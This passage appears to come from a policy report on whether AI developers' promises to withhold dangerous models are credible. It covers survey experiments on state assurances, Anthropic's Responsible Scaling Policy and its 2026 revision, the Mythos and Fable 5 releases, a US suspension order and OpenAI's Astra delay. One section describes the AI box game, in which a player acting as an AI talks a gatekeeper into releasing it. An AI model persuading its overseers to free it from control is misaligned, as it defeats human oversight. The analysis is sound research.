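Political scientists have studied promises between states mainly by asking people to judge invented crises. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018. In their scenario, set in 2025, China demands that the United States recognise China's claim to islands that Japan administers. China threatens to put pressure on American forces in the area if the United States refuses, and says it looks forward to peaceful relations. Respondents learned that either China or the United States was militarily stronger in the region. They also learned that China had either kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam for five years or had since pressed Vietnam for more.

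Respondents then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely China was to leave American forces alone if the United States gave way. A record of keeping the deal raised confidence in China's restraint by 0.34 points, and respondents who read about this record were also about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand. Chinese military superiority lowered confidence in China's restraint by 0.18 points but made its threat more believable, by 0.40 points.

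These results support two of the models' conclusions: a shift in power makes a promise harder to believe, and evidence of restraint makes a state that promises restraint easier to trust. But both effects are small. Individual answers typically differed from the average by about 1.2 points, and China's record explained only about 2 per cent of the variation. The scenario also gave China superiority in only one region, whereas a state with a decisive strategic advantage would be far more powerful.

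Officials might also judge differently from the public. Cebul and colleagues expect the effects to differ in size among officials but not in direction, and they found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) studied politicians directly, surveying members of the Israeli parliament about signals that a state is willing to fight. Both tying hands and sinking costs influenced the politicians, as they did the public. How credible the politicians found a signal depended more on their general views on foreign policy than on their experience. Ministers might therefore disagree about whether the same deposit makes a promise credible.

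### What a broken promise costs

In the Vietnam scenario, the version of China that had broken its word had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, avoided this problem in a survey of 1,515 American adults in May 2024. Every respondent read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up, but only some learned that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

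Learning this lowered the share of respondents who thought they would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the share fell by only 5 points, which was not quite statistically significant, though a four-point scale showed a small but significant fall. Takei attributes the difference to people blaming a rival's bad behaviour on its character and an ally's on its circumstances. If the same holds for AI developers, a government may readily forgive a company from its own country. A rival government would judge the company more harshly, but it probably buys little from the company and so has few contracts to cancel.

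Takei also asked respondents whether they supported the change in policy, whether they wanted to work with the country's government, and how far they trusted its government and its citizens. Only three of these eight comparisons, four for each country, showed a significant fall. Willingness to work with the government did not fall significantly for either country. That result matters because a developer loses very little by releasing its system if its customers keep buying, even if nobody believes its promises any more.

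The evidence on voters is mixed. Takei, Levy, McKoy and colleagues found in *Backing Out or Backing In?* that Americans disapproved of a president who broke a promise to stay out of a conflict, but Takei and a co-author could not reproduce that result in 2023.

Patell and Guest describe two ways in which reputation might support a promise of restraint. Rivals may be more likely to believe a state with a good record, and the state may keep its word to protect that record. The surveys of China and Japan provide evidence for the first but can't establish the second, because the respondents were observers giving their opinions and had no promise of their own to keep. Takei accepts that it is still an open question whether reputation costs make promises more credible.

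### Tests of the four signals

In Quek's experiments, each of the four kinds of cost could make a signal more credible when it was high, but only reducible costs also worked when they were low. This is encouraging for refundable deposits, which are a reducible cost. Quek's work is mainly about threats, so the success of high sunk costs doesn't contradict the earlier result that sunk costs can't demonstrate restraint.

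Even for threats, the evidence on sunk costs is mixed. Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) reports three earlier experiments in which senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers did not give way as the senders expected. The costs may have been too low to sway the receivers, which would fit the later results. In any case, a holder should find out what would reassure the counterpart before sinking costs, because they may interpret the same signal differently.

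### From individual players to organisations

Some people have acted out the holder's decision in an online role-play called the AI box game, in which a "gatekeeper" tries for two hours not to release another player, who plays an AI. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a player known as Datawitch reports being certain of winning but then agreeing to the release. Several commenters say that they held out. All these accounts are self-reported and come from uncontrolled games with little or nothing at stake.

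The experiments on promises and signals all used human subjects, and their results may not apply to AI agents that negotiate or carry out agreements for a developer or a state. The students in Vanberg's experiment kept promises partly because they cared about keeping their word. AI models may differ in whether they behave as if they cared about this, and a model's behavior could change when its developer retrains it or gives it new instructions. A counterpart that relied on such an agent would need recent tests of the version in use.

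Organisations differ from individual players too. In the trust game, the person who made the promise also decided whether to keep it and received the $4 for breaking it. In a company, one executive may make the promise and another decide on the release, while shareholders receive most of the gain. Each person may feel less bound than a student who promised a stranger $10. But a company also has lawyers and staff who may object to breaking the promise, and neither trust experiment had anyone in that role.

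None of these designs tests an organisation making a one-time, irreversible choice with very large stakes. The trust game was a one-time choice, but an individual made it for $4. The surveys were about powerful states, but respondents lost nothing if they misjudged a state. A board deciding whether to hand over a model's weights might stand to gain billions and could not take the weights back.

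## What developers promised about withholding models, and what they did

Developers have held back several AI models since 2019. In most cases the developer made no promise, and only decided to hold back for the time being or adopted a policy it could usually rewrite. The clearest promise was one Anthropic made in 2023, which the company withdrew before it had to choose between keeping and breaking it.

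The known cases are the ones that companies or journalists publicised. If a developer shelved a model without announcing it, or secretly gave a favoured customer access to one, nobody outside would know, so we can't use the known cases to estimate how often developers keep their word. Outsiders also can't see what a company stood to gain from a release, so they can only guess from its words and actions which quantity in the base game changed.

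The earliest well-known case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company published a small version and withheld the full one, saying people might misuse it, for example to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. *The Oracle's Gambit* mentions this staged release as a forerunner of its proposal to give defenders a head start. OpenAI had called the staged release an experiment and had not promised to withhold the model for good, so the November release broke no promise. By then the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which suggests its estimate of the harm from release, L, had fallen.

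### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, describing it as a public commitment (Anthropic, 2023). The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to apply the safeguards.

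Anthropic also made the pledge to a government. Its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the British government's support for such policies and called the pledge perhaps the most notable part of a set of protocols that the company was "unilaterally adopting".

Anthropic's promise depended on tests. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for improvements in training methods) and every three months. It designed the tests to show warning signs before a model became dangerous. If a test showed them and the security measures for the next AI Safety Level (ASL) weren't ready, the company would pause training. If the model had already surpassed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. It would not deploy an ASL-3 model until expert testers had tried and failed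 to get seriously dangerous help from it.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep serving its existing models during the pause. In the base game, this would lower G, because a company with other income gains less by breaking its promise. But outsiders had no easy way to check whether Anthropic had prepared its finances for a long delay.

A more serious weakness was that Anthropic's board could change the policy, provided it consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, and published the change before acting on it. A company facing an unwelcome pause could therefore amend its promise instead of breaking it. Suppose that releasing the model would raise the company's payoff by 4, while breaking the promise would lower it by 6 through lost trust and openly amending the promise would lower it by only 2. The company would then gain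 2 overall by amending the promise and releasing the model.

Many breaches would also have been hard to see. Outsiders can tell when a company has launched a model, but only people inside know whether the safeguards were good enough. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version with the original pledge, the chief executive and a member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer made that final judgement. Staff could report breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures, such as running tests, but would not have to judge whether the models it had released were safe.

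Anthropic kept the part of the pledge that it had to act on, activating its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. According to Anthropic (2026), its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it also had no strong evidence that the risk was high. It applied the safeguards as a precaution. It could have used the same uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing, so this counts slightly in Anthropic's favour.

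Anthropic's case is weak evidence about a more expensive pause, though, because the pledge never required the company to give up a major launch while its competitors went ahead. Anthropic expected the security standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees, and later described the cost of the safeguards as reasonable. An aggressive company would also accept that cost if breaking the promise would do it more damage.

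### Why Anthropic withdrew it

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge with a narrower one. The table compares three versions of the policy.

| Version | What Anthropic undertook | When it could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To pause training or delay deployment if the required safeguards weren't ready | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards global catastrophe |
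| May 2025 | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | To delay highly capable models while it had a significant lead, or until it matched competitors that all had strong safeguards | In most other cases, though it would maintain its existing safeguards |

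Anthropic gave competition as its main reason in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. It said the thresholds had proved hard to apply, and the uncertainty made it difficult to persuade anyone else to act. It also said that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models alone. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted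 in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it again mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

If these reasons are true, the gain from breaking the pledge had risen or would soon rise, and no regulator was going to add a penalty large enough to offset that gain. In the base game, promises fail in this way. But a company that had never intended to pause could have given the same reasons, so we can't tell from them which type Anthropic is or how much it would have lost by pausing.

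Anthropic's new promise is weaker than its old one but easier to believe. Suppose breaking its word would lower Anthropic's payoff by 4, while pausing would lower it by 1 if Anthropic were a year ahead of its competitors and by 6 if they were level. The old promise would then have been credible only when Anthropic was ahead, and the new one applies mainly in that case. The new promise also covers only highly capable models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

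A breach of the new promise would be even harder to detect. Under it, Anthropic would keep delaying "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". To prove a breach, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic's executives believed about their competitors' unreleased models. The other condition requires strong evidence about the safeguards of every competitor with a comparable model, and Anthropic again decides whether it has that evidence.

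The 2026 policy added more public reporting. Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining its reasons for going ahead. If the argument that other companies' models posed risks anyway played a major role in the decision to go ahead, its board and the Trust would have to approve. An outside expert had to review a report only if it covered highly capable models and left out important information. These reports could improve a government's estimate of L, but they don't penalise release.

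Anthropic revised the policy four times in 29 months, ending with the February version, and four more times by 8 July, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4. A government that relied on any one version would have to keep checking whether it still applied, though frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes so quickly.

### Whether it broke its word

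Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in its text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

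A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed. Anthropic employees had told the commenter that the company might revise the policy as it learned more, but not that the policy depended on what other companies did. The commenter argued that Anthropic could have written that condition down if it had applied all along.

Anthropic's own documents support the commenter about 2023. That year's emergency clause was narrow, and Anthropic said in a footnote that it would not lower a model's safety level just because other companies' language models were dangerous, since this could lead to a race to the bottom. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace the broader exception for careless competitors to the policy's second version, which appeared in October 2024. By 2025 the exception was in a footnote to the published policy. The pledge had become conditional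 well before Anthropic removed it, but many people who had heard the original version didn't notice.

Anthropic amended its promise under a procedure it had announced from the start. That defence is of limited use to a counterpart, which wants to know whether the holder will still withhold dangerous models in three years. If the holder can cancel the promise when keeping it becomes burdensome, the counterpart should give it little more weight than a statement of present intentions.

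The amendment did reduce trust in Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard every laboratory's safety commitments as worthless. If the second group is large, other developers bear part of the loss of trust, which weakens reputation as a deterrent. For example, if breaking a promise destroys trust worth 6 but half of the loss falls on competitors, the company that breaks it loses only 3, less than the 4 it gains.

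Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a pledge it wouldn't keep. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Any promise that depends on the developer's own tests has this problem, but a developer could address it by having somebody else run the tests instead of dropping the promise.

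Williams and Freund also have a good argument against Anthropic. If the problem is a lack of collective action, the company should press harder for regulation. In March, they thought its efforts fell short of what its own reasoning required. Anthropic's October proposal to let California's officials challenge releases in court was a step toward meeting that requirement.

The pledge may have influenced others more than it bound Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example. California, New York and the European Union then drew on these policies when they wrote rules for developers. Anthropic welcomed this, saying that governments had begun to require companies to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company that fails to publish this information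 can now face a legal penalty, but it still writes much of the policy itself. Other companies may also follow Anthropic in weakening their policies.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, less than two months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic held back a model that it called its most capable yet. It announced the decision to the public in the technical report on Claude Mythos Preview, writing that the large increase in capabilities "has led us to decide not to make it generally available". WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes a second statement, in which Anthropic said it had no plans to make this model generally available but eventually wanted users to be able to deploy "Mythos-class models at scale". Here Anthropic was stating an intention, and it openly left itself room to release a similar model.

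Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. The company set a price for members of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes). In this report's terms, Anthropic released the model to selected users and withheld it from everyone else. It could earn some money in the meantime, so withholding the model may have cost much less than the pause it had promised in 2023.

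On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier the company had considered existing safeguards insufficient for such a model. Fable 5 came with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5, a version with some of those safeguards removed, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

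This did not break a promise, because Anthropic had never said that it would withhold every model of this class, and it hadn't released Mythos Preview itself to the public. Still, a government that had relied on the April announcement to predict when the public would have such capabilities would have had only about two months to prepare. The announcement covered only one model, but the government needed to prepare for the capabilities of any model from the company.

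The safeguards suggest that L had fallen, because a model that refuses dangerous requests does less harm. But G may also have risen, if Anthropic expected a competitor to launch something similar. Either change would explain the June launch. Independent tests from before the launch, showing how often users could get round the safeguards, would help show which mattered more. If the safeguards worked well, the company had a good reason to release the model even if it cared about the harm. If they worked badly, competition would be the better explanation.

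The case does show that a holder may exercise restraint it never promised. Anthropic's February policy set no threshold for hacking abilities, and Williams and Freund note that it dropped cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as something to watch. Yet these abilities were a large part of the reason Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. A counterpart would have underestimated Anthropic's caution in April by looking only at its formal policy, and overestimated it in June by looking only at the April decision.

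### The order to suspend Fable 5

The US government issued an order under its export powers three days after Fable 5 became available. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* dates the order to 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. CNA's report, cited earlier, confirms that the government issued the order.

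Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans. In the base game's terms, this made the government's own loss from acting, c, larger than it would have been if Anthropic could have identified its foreign users. Few online services know each user's nationality, and *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI companies to consider whether they now needed to check it. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

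The order against Fable 5 was preventive action, not a penalty for a broken promise, because Anthropic had not promised to withhold the model. It came after the release, which the base game doesn't allow, and was possible because the model ran on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. Suppose that stopping a release after three days limits the harm to 1 instead of 10, and that issuing the order adds a loss of 2 for the government. The government then loses 3 in total if the developer is aggressive, so it can accept a promise when it thinks the chance of that is as high as 67 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the base game.

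A government that can act later has less reason to act now, which should at first reassure developers of hosted models. But they also have to allow for an order that arrives without warning. If Anthropic had known that a launch could end in a worldwide shutdown within days, it would have expected to gain less from launching. The same order would have achieved very little if Anthropic had published the weights.

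### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would test the model further and pause internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. "Critical" is a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's equivalent of Anthropic's policy. A model that reaches it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

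OpenAI said it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It did not promise to withhold the model, so a government could expect a release and only needed to ask when it would come and with what protections.

OpenAI also paused some training, which is different from delaying a release. It stopped certain work, including some of Astra's training, for two weeks after the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's own agents. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company used the time to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

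Sam Altman presented the pause as consistent with OpenAI's earlier statements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that he wrote "we always said we would take action" if the company felt that capabilities were outstripping safety. It would have been hard to catch OpenAI breaking this promise, because it applies only when the company itself feels that capabilities have moved too fast, and almost any response would count as action. Anthropic's 2023 pledge was much more specific, which made it more useful to a counterpart and more embarrassing to withdraw.

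Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. This is weak evidence that OpenAI was by then more restrained, because the companies had different models and different recent accidents, and both were expected to sell shares to the public. Anthropic itself announced a delay in training at the end of November.

An aggressive company might also choose a delay like OpenAI's. OpenAI had seen the government shut down a competitor's model in June, three days after launch. If it expected a similar order after releasing Astra immediately, waiting a month was worthwhile whether or not it cared about the harm. As with sunk costs in the signalling games, the delay therefore doesn't show that OpenAI was restrained.

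OpenAI began the release on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. By then it had classified Astra as its first model to reach the critical threshold. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a staged release, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists new protections including encrypted copies of the model, constant monitoring and compulsory alignment tests before internal use. It also reports that Astra is much harder than its predecessor to trick into ignoring its safeguards.

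These steps probably reduced L more than they reduced G. OpenAI could sell most of what Astra does while limiting its strongest hacking functions to a small group of trusted testers. A company can sustain this more easily than withholding the whole model, because it gives up only part of the income. It still isn't a commitment, because OpenAI controls the list of testers and could add to it without breaking any promise. Outsiders might not find out until somebody misused the access.
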